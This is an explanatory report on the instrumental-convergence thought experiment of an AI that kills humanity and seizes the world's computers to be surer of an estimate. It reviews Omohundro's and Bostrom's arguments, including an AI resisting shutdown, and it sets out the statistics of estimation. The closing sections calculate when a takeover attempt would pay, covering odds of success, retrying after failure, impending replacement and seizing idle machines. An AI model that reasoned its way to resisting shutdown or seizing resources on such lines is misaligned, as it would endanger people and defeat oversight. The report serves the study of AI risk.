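# The AI that seizes the world's computers to be more certain of a number: a thought experiment about instrumental convergence

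## What does the scenario say, and where does it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the idea, from AI safety research, that machines with very different ultimate aims would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. Writers usually explain it with a story about a machine that does terrible harm while carrying out a harmless task. One of the shortest comes from *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an explainer for general readers that the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox on 21 December 2018. The EA Handbook, a collection of readings on effective altruism, reposted the article in 2020.

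In the scenario, people develop a sophisticated AI system and give it the goal of estimating some number with high confidence. The AI works out that it could be more confident in its result if it had all the world's computing hardware, and that it would have free use of that hardware if there were no people. It wipes out humanity with a biological weapon and "then calculates the number with higher confidence."

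Piper doesn't say which number it is, and the story doesn't depend on it. The scenario was meant to show that an AI can cause harm by pursuing a goal, without any hostility. The AI, which this report calls the estimator, pursues the goal its makers gave it, and people die because their deaths make it more certain of the number.

### The ideas behind the story

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal. A driver who hears of a traffic jam and takes the back streets home is acting as an agent. The definition doesn't specify what the system is made of. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied it to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, arguing that the same pressures act on all of them.

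An agent's goals can be final or instrumental. Someone who saves up for a train ticket to see an old friend wants the visit for its own sake, so the visit is a final goal. The ticket is an instrumental goal because they want it only as a way to make the visit. If the friend came to see them instead, they would no longer need the ticket.

Expected utility is the standard way to compare actions whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose a traveller values catching a train at 10 and missing it at 0. A bus to the station gives a 70% chance of catching it, for an expected utility of 7. A taxi gives a 95% chance, for 9.5. If the fare is as bad as losing 1 point of value, the taxi's total falls to 8.5, which is still better than the bus. The fare matters only because the traveller cares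 about money. A traveller who cared only about catching the train would take the taxi at any price. Similarly, the estimator's only goal is the estimate, so a human death matters to it only if the death affects the estimate.

Confidence, or credence, is the probability an agent assigns to its answer being right, or right within a stated margin. For example, a visitor to a village fair guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets and is 30% sure of being within 20 of the truth. The visitor then counts one layer, multiplies by the number of layers and gets 400 again. The answer is the same, but the visitor's confidence has risen to 80%. Compute means computing hardware and the calculation it can do in a given time. A rack of servers has more compute than a laptop, so it can process a home video in minutes when the laptop would need all night.

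*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a machine clever enough to take over the world's computers could still care a great deal about a number. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly the ability to predict, plan and find means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. An AI's only purpose might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks such an AI would even be easier to build than one with human values.

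The orthogonality thesis allows for some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't require morality to be subjective. Bostrom points out that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so while it allows for the estimator, it gives no reason to think that someone will build it.

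Orthogonality is not alarming by itself, either. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who held nearly the same premise, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and found it reassuring. Pinker argued that the urge to depose masters and massacre bystanders comes from the way natural selection shaped one species of primate, and that intelligent machines have no need of it. That would be enough to dismiss the fear if only a desire for conquest could lead to conquest. The estimator has no such desire, so the case for fearing it depends on a further claim about the means it would use to reach its goal.

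### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro made that claim in the 2008 lecture, using a chess-playing robot as the example. He chose it in reply to another speaker, Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro said chess robots could be dangerous too. Unless its designers took great care, such a robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

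The argument starts from the robot's goal and works out what would serve it. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own standard almost anything that keeps it running is better than being stopped. It has a reason to improve its software, because better play would help in every later game. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because changing that goal would be disastrous by the standard of the goal it has now. And more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost every goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from the website that carries Omohundro's lectures, applies this last point to the robot, arguing that it will develop subgoals to acquire more computational resources, which it needs to run its algorithms, and more money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors. The chess robot is then similar to the estimator,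 since both want hardware in order to think.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the part about switching off to one line, that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off. Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily, while some lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout against it.

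The reasoning is simple, but it applies only to a system that chooses by consequences and foresees them well. Omohundro argued that powerful systems would become like that. Economists have proved that others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and travel in circles, ending up no better off by its own standards. Competition gives agents a reason to fix only the mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and remove those that took few enough resources to fix.

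Bostrom was less sure of this step. An agent that does not expect to meet a bookmaker who could exploit it, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it may save effort by not correcting them. This weakens the case for expecting every advanced AI to become a perfect maximiser. There can still be reason to expect such an AI to seek resources, because a planner can recognise that a second computer would help even if its preferences are not perfectly coherent.

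Bostrom also named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People with all sorts of aims fill in tax returns, for example, because failing to do so would get in the way of most of those aims, but few feel a drive to do it.

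The two lists overlap heavily. The last column applies them to the estimator.

| Shared instrumental goal | Omohundro | Bostrom | What it would mean for the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation | If someone switches it off halfway, the estimate stays rough |
| Keeping the same goal | Preserving the utility function | Goal-content integrity | With a new goal, it would drop the number |
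| Thinking better | Self-improvement, with clear goals and rational choice | Cognitive enhancement | Better methods get more out of the same hardware |
| Having better tools | Improving its own hardware, as part of self-improvement | Technological perfection | Faster chips do more calculation in the same time |
| Having more to work with | Acquiring space, time, free energy and matter | Resource acquisition | More computers |

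Omohundro and Bostrom both attached conditions to their claims. An agent might deliberately change its own goal, for instance by becoming vengeful and letting others see it, to deter attacks. Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's claim about acquiring resources is strongest for an agent that has no serious rivals and has the technology to turn raw matter into whatever it needs. Without that technology, investing in more resources may be wasteful, and when an agent faces equals, its reasons for acquiring them depend on strategy in complicated ways.

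According to Bostrom, convergence lets an observer predict which instrumental goals an agent will have, but not the specific actions it will take to pursue them. So the thesis gives reason to expect that the estimator would value more compute. In Piper's story, it takes every computer on Earth and kills everyone to keep them. That is a much more specific prediction, and it needs premises about the estimator's powers, its alternatives and the risks of failure.

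### From Minsky's remark to Piper's story

Piper's story descends from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. The remark became widely known through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The 2003 edition credits Minsky with the idea that a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis could end up taking over everything on the planet to build itself better computers for the job. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, remained open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.

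Minsky's exact words are less certain. Two years before that edition, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) gave a version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in which the machine consumes the whole solar system. He credited it to Minsky from memory and noted that the original phrasing was slightly different. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, also uses the solar system and reports Minsky's authorship as hearsay. In all these versions, the task is a question in pure mathematics, with no physical product, and the machine uses physical resources only to calculate.

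Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a name, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", and an explicit death toll. In this version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged for computation) and exterminates humanity in the process. The story was already a stock objection among people who doubted that anyone could make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought it described an avoidable mistake, a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal defeats the goal itself. Putting on one's shoes before one's socks is a small example.

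On this account, it could happen in two ways. In the first, the AI cares about people and tackles the hypothesis because somebody asked it to, but doesn't look far enough ahead to see what its plan would do to them. Yudkowsky considered this unlikely in a powerful machine. A simple check on how many grams of matter an action affects would prompt the AI to think harder before acting, and an AI able to rebuild the solar system could notice that destroying it is unfriendly. Designers would also see plenty of small mistakes of this sort in the laboratory before a large one.

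The second way is to make the proof the AI's only final goal. Yudkowsky called that "sheer gibbering stupidity". People who want a proof want it for the sake of something else. They want someone to be there to read it, and they do not want it enough to kill six billion people. A designer who gives the AI the task without the reasons for it turns the humans' instrumental goal into the machine's final goal. The estimator is exactly this kind of machine. Yudkowsky conceded that subtler forms of the same error were common, especially among people who thought about AI in terms of control and supposed that a goal becomes safer when the machine treats it as absolute. His concession weakens the easy reply to Piper that nobody sensible would build such a thing.

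In 2003 a version appeared in which the AI makes paperclips instead of doing mathematics. Yudkowsky mentioned such an AI in a post to the Extropians mailing list that March, and Bostrom used one in the paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the same year. The paperclip maximiser, an AI that aims only at making as many paperclips as possible, became the best-known story of this kind and the subject of a video game. The Riemann machine completes its task once it finds a proof, but the paperclip maximiser always has another paperclip to make. It can also turn matter into its product as well as into equipment. Bostrom has argued that such an AI would prefer a world without people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

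In 2012, Bostrom returned to calculation in the conclusion of *The Superintelligent Will*, which considers an AI with the final goal of calculating decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and humans may be threats and are certainly physical resources. It might cooperate with people while that yielded more decimals, but it would turn on them at once if it expected more from destroying the human species. This version has almost everything that Piper's has, and it says explicitly, as the shorter stories do not, that the AI would kill people only if it expected to achieve its goal better by doing so.

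Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then grouped these scenarios under the term "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI that "redirects most resources to infrastructure, at our expense", with the Riemann machine and the paperclip maximiser as examples. The term emphasises how vast the AI's apparatus is compared with the small task it serves. Certainty is already the motive in Bostrom's further argument that an AI with a fixed number of paperclips to make would keep building to be surer of its count.

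The philosopher John Danaher, who reviewed the argument in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was unsure what to make of it. Bostrom kept answering objections by raising further possibilities, and Danaher could not say how far-fetched a possibility must be before one may ignore it, since outlandish things might become probable once very advanced AI exists. Every story of this kind has the same problem, because it can show that a chain of reasoning is coherent without showing how likely it is.

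Piper's 2018 version, like the Riemann example, gives the AI a question with an answer. It also makes certainty, which was a motive in Bostrom's paperclip example, part of the goal itself. The Riemann machine needs its computers to find a proof at all, whereas the estimator could give a number on its first day. Everything it does after that is meant to increase its confidence, and its final answer may be exactly the one it had before everyone died.

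In earlier versions of the scenario, the machine converts the solar system into computing hardware, and people die because they live in it and are made of its matter. The estimator in Piper's story seizes only the computers that already exist. This requires less speculative engineering, but it no longer explains the deaths, since a data centre can change hands without harming anyone in the next town. Piper's explanation is that killing people gives the estimator free use of the hardware. A reader can accept that the estimator would want every computer in the world and still doubt that killing their owners would be a good way to get them.

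## How would more computing hardware make an estimate more certain?

The estimator's plan depends on more hardware making it more certain of its number. For many numbers it would, but how much more certain depends on the kind of number, the method of calculation and the source of the remaining doubt. A computer can become more certain by taking more samples, repeating a check or searching for a proof, and extra hardware helps with these at very different rates.

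### Sampling

Estimating pi is a simple example. Suppose a square with sides of length 1 contains a quarter of a circle of radius 1, centred on one corner. The quarter circle covers π/4 of the square, or about 78.5%. A program can therefore estimate pi by scattering points at random over the square, counting the fraction that land inside the quarter circle and multiplying by 4. This is an example of a Monte Carlo method.

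With only a few points, luck matters a great deal. The standard error measures how far chance typically throws the estimate off. If p is the fraction of the square inside the curve and N is the number of points, then

standard error = 4 × √(p(1 − p)/N) ≈ 1.64/√N

The square root arises because independent errors partly cancel. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* derives it for any average of independent random draws, and shows that making the error 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many draws. For pi, the standard error is about 0.16 with 100 points and about 1.6 millionths with 10^12. With 100 times the hardware, the program could draw 10^14 points in the same time and reduce the error to 0.16 millionths. Each further decimal place would take another 100 times as many points.

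About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth. So 10^12 points give 95% confidence that pi lies within 3.3 millionths of the program's answer. With more hardware, the program can either narrow that margin at 95% confidence or raise the confidence for the same margin.

| Hardware | Points drawn in the same time | Margin at 95% confidence | Chance of being more than 3.3 millionths out |
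|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^12 | 3.3 millionths | 1 in 22 |
| 4 times | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 millionths | 1 in 17,000 |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10^13 | 0.8 millionths | 1 in 10^15 |
| 100 times | 10^14 | 0.33 millionths | less than 1 in 10^80 |

As hardware is added, the margin of error shrinks slowly, but the chance that the estimate falls outside a fixed margin drops quickly. Piper's phrase "high confidence" could refer to a narrow margin or to a small chance of falling outside a fixed one. An estimator that seeks an ever narrower margin will always have a use for more computers, but one that only has to be within 3.3 millionths has almost nothing to gain from more sampling once it has 16 times its original hardware.

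The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows 100-fold in a little under four years. Epoch AI also finds that the top laboratories don't use much of this capacity, so an AI running at one of them would have plenty left to take. But if it began with a tenth of the world's hardware and took all the rest, its margin of error would become only about 3.2 times narrower. A longer run can also substitute for more hardware, since one machine running for 100 days draws as many points as 100 machines running for a day.

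A better method can improve an estimate more than extra hardware does. The mathematician Caflisch describes quasi-random points, which a program spaces more evenly than chance would. With these points, the error falls almost in inverse proportion to their number, so 100 times the hardware makes it nearly 100 times smaller. People who calculate digits of pi use series instead of scattered points. The first term of the best-known modern series is correct to 13 decimal places, while 10^12 random points give about five. A capable estimator would presumably look for a shortcut like this before it looked for more computers, though it could want both. The case for taking all the hardware is strongest for numbers that have no such shortcut.

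### Repeated checks and proofs

Some questions have no margin of error to narrow, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose someone asks for the first prime number above 10^300. The estimator can check the candidates in order, but confirming that one is prime by trying every possible factor would take far longer than the age of the universe. Computers usually use the Miller–Rabin test instead, which looks for signs that a number is not prime.

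Here is how the test works for the number 341. If 341 were prime, dividing 2^340 by it would leave a remainder of 1, and it does. The test then halves the exponent. If 341 were prime, the remainder could only be 1 or 340, because no other remainder gives 1 when squared. 2^170 leaves 1, so 341 passes again, and the test halves the exponent once more. This time 2^85 leaves 32, which is neither 1 nor 340, so 341 can't be prime. Its factors are 11 and 31.

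Each round of the test uses a randomly chosen number in place of the 2. A prime passes every round, but a composite number, which is a product of smaller numbers, passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. Each round therefore cuts the chance of mistaking a composite number for a prime at least fourfold. That chance is less than one in a million after 10 rounds and less than one in 10^30 after 50.

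The chance that a number which has passed the test is composite depends on how rare primes are, as well as on how often composites pass. Only about 1 in 690 of the numbers near 10^300 is prime, so the estimator should start by assuming that any given candidate is probably composite. After 10 successful rounds, the odds are at least 1,500 to 1 that the candidate is prime, and five more rounds raise them to more than 1.5 million to 1. An ordinary laptop can run all 15 rounds in well under a second, so the world's other computers are of very little use for a number of this kind.

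When an estimate depends on finding a proof, confidence can stay the same for years and then jump almost to 1 once the proof is found. More hardware raises the chance of finding it by a given date, but how much it helps depends on the search method. If a program writes proofs in an alphabet of ten symbols and tries every combination, each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so 100 times the hardware lets it reach proofs only two symbols longer in the same time. A program that can recognise promising steps can do far more with the same hardware.

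Partial results can also change how likely a statement seems. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall in *Logical Induction* that they were tempted to trust the conjecture more after the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. They found that ordinary probability theory could not tell them how much more trust the result justified.

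### Why an agent can expect to become surer

An agent can expect a calculation it hasn't done yet to make it more confident, without knowing which answer it will become more confident in. If it knew that the calculation would favour a particular answer, it ought to favour that answer already.

Suppose the estimator assigns probability 0.6 to the number being 7 and 0.4 to it being 8, and it can run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The test will give 7 with probability 0.58, which is the sum of 0.54 (the number is 7 and the test is right) and 0.04 (the number is 8 and the test is wrong). If it does, the estimator's confidence in 7 will rise to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The test will give 8 with probability 0.42, in which case confidence in 8 will rise to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86.

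Averaged over both results, the estimator's confidence in 7 is 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14, which is 0.6, the same as before the test. But the estimator can give whichever answer looks more likely after the test, and its confidence in that answer averages 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86, which is 0.9. So before running the test, it can expect its confidence in its final answer to rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result, a theorem, in a 1967 note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent that acts at once has to pick one act for every case, while an agent that first makes a free observation can pick the best act for each thing it might see. On average, observing first is at least as good, and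 it is better if some possible observation would change the agent's choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If each American state has the tax system that gives its own residents the highest total income, the country's total can't be lower than under any single national system. For the estimator, the acts are the answers it could give, and an answer is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

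Under the theorem, the gain can be zero. Suppose the estimator is already 95% sure of 7 and has the same 90% reliable test. If the test points to 8, the likelier answer is still 7, at about 0.68. The test can't change the estimator's answer, so expected confidence stays at 0.95. Two such tests with independent errors can change it, because 8 becomes the likelier answer if both point to 8. The possibility of catching a mistake this way raises expected confidence to about 0.98. An agent that is already quite sure may therefore gain nothing from a little more calculation but something from a lot more. This gives some support to Piper's scenario, in which the estimator wants hardware on an enormous scale.

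Good's theorem, however, covers only free information, which Ahmed and Salow explain means information that requires giving up no money, time or opportunity. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. The reader could reasonably refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel. Wheeler reports the usual reply, which is that the information in such cases isn't really free, because learning it does some harm that the agent should weigh against the benefit of a better choice. An attempt to seize the world's computers could fail and leave the estimator much worse off, so the theorem doesn't show that it should try.

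Ahmed and Salow also have a stranger counterexample, in which looking does harm although nobody pays for it. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so they think the number is probably even, when it is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so a glance always misleads them about whether the number is odd or even, and anyone who had to bet on this would do better not to look.

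The example depends on a disputed account of perception, in which people can't always tell exactly what evidence they have. If they could, they would know that only a hand at 53 produces that evidence, and they would get the right answer. A program that keeps an exact record of its results should avoid this problem, but a machine with blurry sensors and an inaccurate model of how they work might not.

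### Numbers that mathematics has already settled

Good's proof is about observations, such as the result of an experiment. A digit of pi is different, because the definition of pi already fixes it. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast the 87,653rd digit with a hidden coin toss, whose result no amount of thinking will reveal. Thinking is enough to find the digit, but it is reasonable to be unsure of it before doing the calculation. They call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about the world.

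Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Since that is a mathematical truth, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything, so more hardware would not make it more certain. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of this problem back at least to a 1950 work by the same I. J. Good.

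Real machines have to calculate, and the arithmetic of the test applies to their calculations too. Before the calculation, a sensible reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. It expects the calculation to raise its confidence in its best answer from 10% to nearly 100%, whichever digit that turns out to be. Its expected future confidence in any particular digit, such as 7, is still 10%, because it has one chance in ten of ending up almost certain of 7 and nine in ten of ruling it out.

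*Logical Induction* gives a mathematical account of how a reasoner could hold such probabilities sensibly, using a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price can serve as the reasoner's probability. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a 7", for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could profit by selling them all, since only about a tenth would pay out. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 10 cents, even though nobody has calculated the digits.

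Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer could run a logical inductor. They also prove a "no expected net update" theorem. Roughly, over a long series of questions, the probability that a logical inductor gives to a statement today comes to match the average probability it expects to give after more thought. It also learns to trust its later beliefs, so its current probability for a statement, given that it will later be more than 95% sure of it, is about 95% or more. So an agent can have good reason to think longer about a purely mathematical number without knowing which answer the extra thought will favour.

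*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but it is a theory of ideal reasoning, not a design for a machine. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. It wastes resources, its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply, and it doesn't choose what to work on. The estimator would have to make that choice, judging whether to use another hour on a million computers for sampling, checking or looking for a new method.

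### Doubt that calculation cannot remove

All the pi figures assume that the program works. Suppose a bug shifts every estimate upwards by one millionth. *Monte Carlo error I*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard formula for the mean-square error, which is the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

mean-square error = bias² + variance

Drawing more points reduces the variance, which comes from chance, but not the bias, which is a systematic shift. With 10^12 points, the typical total error would be about 1.9 millionths. Having 100 times the hardware would reduce it to 1.01 millionths, and another hundredfold increase would reduce it to 1.0001 millionths, but it would never fall below the bias of one millionth. The program would also become more confident in a wrong answer. With 10^14 points, its 95% confidence interval would extend 0.33 millionths either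 side of its answer, while the answer would be off by one millionth.

A careful reasoner has to allow for mistakes of this kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how, using reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is really the chance of a disaster given that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

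P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

The same reasoning applies to the estimate of pi, where the doubt is less than 10^-80 only if the theory, the program and the chips are all sound. If there is one chance in 1,000 of a flaw somewhere, and a flaw would spoil the answer half the time, the real doubt is about one in 2,000, and scattering more points doesn't reduce it.

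Ord and colleagues thought one in 1,000 was a reasonable guess at the chance that a person makes a mistake in a single simple calculation, given that hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases they looked at. Computers make fewer slips but have hidden faults. In 1993, a fault in the arithmetic of Intel's Pentium chip affected 3 to 5 million processors. A widely used search routine in the programming language Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists. A calculation spread over every computer in the world would probably run into faults that appear only at extreme sizes.

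Hardware can also help with this, if the estimator uses it to check its work. It could write a second program from scratch and run it on a different make of chip. If each program has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to get when the same AI writes both programs, since it may make the same mistake twice. Some checks take much less computing than repeating the work. Freivalds' algorithm tests whether a computer has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly without repeating the multiplication, and each round at least halves the chance of missing an error. So an estimator that has nothing more to gain from sampling might still benefit from more computers, which it could use for checking.

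Checking also can't correct a misunderstanding of the question. If the number is a city's population, for example, someone has to decide whether to include students who live there only in term time. A program that counts the wrong group can count it more and more exactly without getting closer to the number its makers wanted.

Many estimates are uncertain mainly because data is missing. Suppose the estimator has to predict how far from Earth an asteroid will pass. It can simulate the orbit millions of times, but each simulation starts from measurements of the asteroid's position and velocity. If errors in these measurements leave an uncertainty of 1,000 kilometres and the limited number of simulations contributes 1 kilometre, the total is about 1,000.0005 kilometres, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Running more simulations on all the world's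 computers could remove only the last half metre. A few more nights of observation with a good telescope might remove hundreds of kilometres. An estimator with this task would therefore want telescopes, and perhaps the people who know how to run them, more than it would want processors.

Some doubt will remain even with good data and good programs. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of exactly 1 can never change its mind. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's law to the advice to keep 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the advice to mathematics, where a reasoner should avoid extreme probabilities until it has a proof or a disproof. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the probability their logical inductors give it settles strictly between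 0 and 1, even in the limit of endless thought.

A proof doesn't remove all doubt in practice, because the machine still depends on its memory and on the program that checked the proof. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, and that independent arguments reduce the remaining doubt but never bring it to zero.

The estimator would therefore always have a little doubt left, and more hardware might always remove some of it. But the possible gain shrinks as confidence grows. At 99% confidence in a fixed answer, further work could add at most one percentage point, and at 99.9999%, at most one ten-thousandth of a point. A person would stop long before then because they have other things to do. The estimator has no other goal, so its only reason to pass up even a tiny gain would be the risk that pursuing it would make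 the estimate worse.

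## When would seizing the hardware and killing everyone be the best plan?

Whether the estimator should try to take over the world's computers depends on its chances of success, what would happen if it failed, and how well it could do by quieter means. Piper's story is only a few lines long and doesn't discuss any of these.

### The argument step by step

The ending of the story follows from seven premises, and Piper leaves four of them unstated.

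1. The estimator takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Its goal is to estimate a number with high confidence.
3. Nothing else has any value for it. (Unstated)
4. It would be more confident if it had all the world's computing hardware, and it would have free use of that hardware if there were no people.
5. An attempt to kill everyone and take the hardware would succeed. (Unstated)
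6. A failed attempt would cost it little. (Unstated)
7. No cheaper plan would make it as confident. (Unstated)

Conclusion: the estimator kills everyone and takes the hardware.

Premises 5 and 6 are stronger than the argument needs. If success were certain, the consequences of failure wouldn't matter, and even a small chance of success would be enough if failure left the estimator no worse off. Between these extremes, the estimator has to weigh the gain against the risk.

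### How good the odds have to be

Let c0 be the confidence the estimator can reach without seizing anything, c1 its confidence after a successful seizure, and cf its confidence after a failed one. If it values confidence for its own sake and has a chance p of succeeding, the attempt is worth making when

p × c1 + (1 − p) × cf > c0

which rearranges to

p > (c0 − cf)/(c1 − cf)

This calculation is the report's own, and it uses nothing beyond the definition of expected utility.

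Say the estimator can reach 99% certainty without seizing anything and would reach 99.99% with all the hardware. If it tries to seize the hardware and fails, its makers switch off most of its machines and it has to answer from a rough first pass, at 50%. It has less than one percentage point to gain and 49 to lose, so it should try only if its chance of success exceeds 0.49/0.4999, or about 98%.

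The threshold is much lower, about 0.50, if the estimator measures confidence by log-odds. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the base-10 logarithm of 99 is just under 2. The logarithm is just under 4 for 99.99% and 0 for 50%, so going from 99% to 99.99% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 99%. This scale is a reasonable one for a machine that checks its own work. Each round of the Miller–Rabin test multiplies the odds by at least four, so it adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds however sure the machine already is. A designer who told an AI to be highly confident could have meant either measure, and the choice would decide whether the AI gambled on a 60% chance of success.

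If failing leaves the estimator no worse off than not trying, cf equals c0 and the threshold is zero. An estimator that nobody catches, or whose makers restart it, can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

| Situation | c0 | c1 | cf | Chance of success needed, by confidence | By log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
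| The example above | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Failure costs nothing | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | any | any |
| Its makers will soon replace it | 0.7 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| It is already very sure | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.67 |

The last two rows differ from the first mainly in c0, the best confidence the estimator can reach by any other plan. A machine that expects to lose its hardware next week has a poor alternative, so seizure can be its best plan even at poor odds of success. Premise 7 matters so much because a machine with a good alternative needs better odds.

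### What the cheaper plans would achieve

Estimates of the world's AI hardware are usually given in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI's open database *AI Chip Sales* uses it as the unit because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many simple operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some 12 to 16 million of them were running, and the rest were waiting to be installed. The stock had tripled in a year. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some 60 giant data centres had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's total. That would imply a total of about 44 million,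 but this is a rough estimate because some of those sites were still under construction.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute use in December 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Suppose the estimator runs at a lab of this size and starts with the research half, 0.87 million, for a year. The table shows how much each plan would shrink the error from random sampling, which falls with the square root of the hardware. Every row except the second assumes a one-year run.

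| Plan | Hardware, in millions of H100-equivalents | How many times narrower the margin gets |
|---|---|---|
| Use what it has | 0.87 | 1 |
| Use what it has for four years | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Ask for the lab's other half | 1.74 | 1.4 |
| Ask, and rent 300,000 more | 2.04 | 1.5 |
| Wait three years while the world's stock grows, keeping the same share | 23.5 | 5.2 |
| Take idle machines | 4.9 | 2.4 |
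| Take everything | 20 | 4.8 |
| Take everything and kill everyone | 20, with no new ones | 4.8 |

The figure for renting comes from Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The row for idle machines is based on a guess that a quarter of the 16 million running chips are idle at any given time. Breaking in to use them would carry much the same risk of discovery as a larger break-in, for half the improvement.

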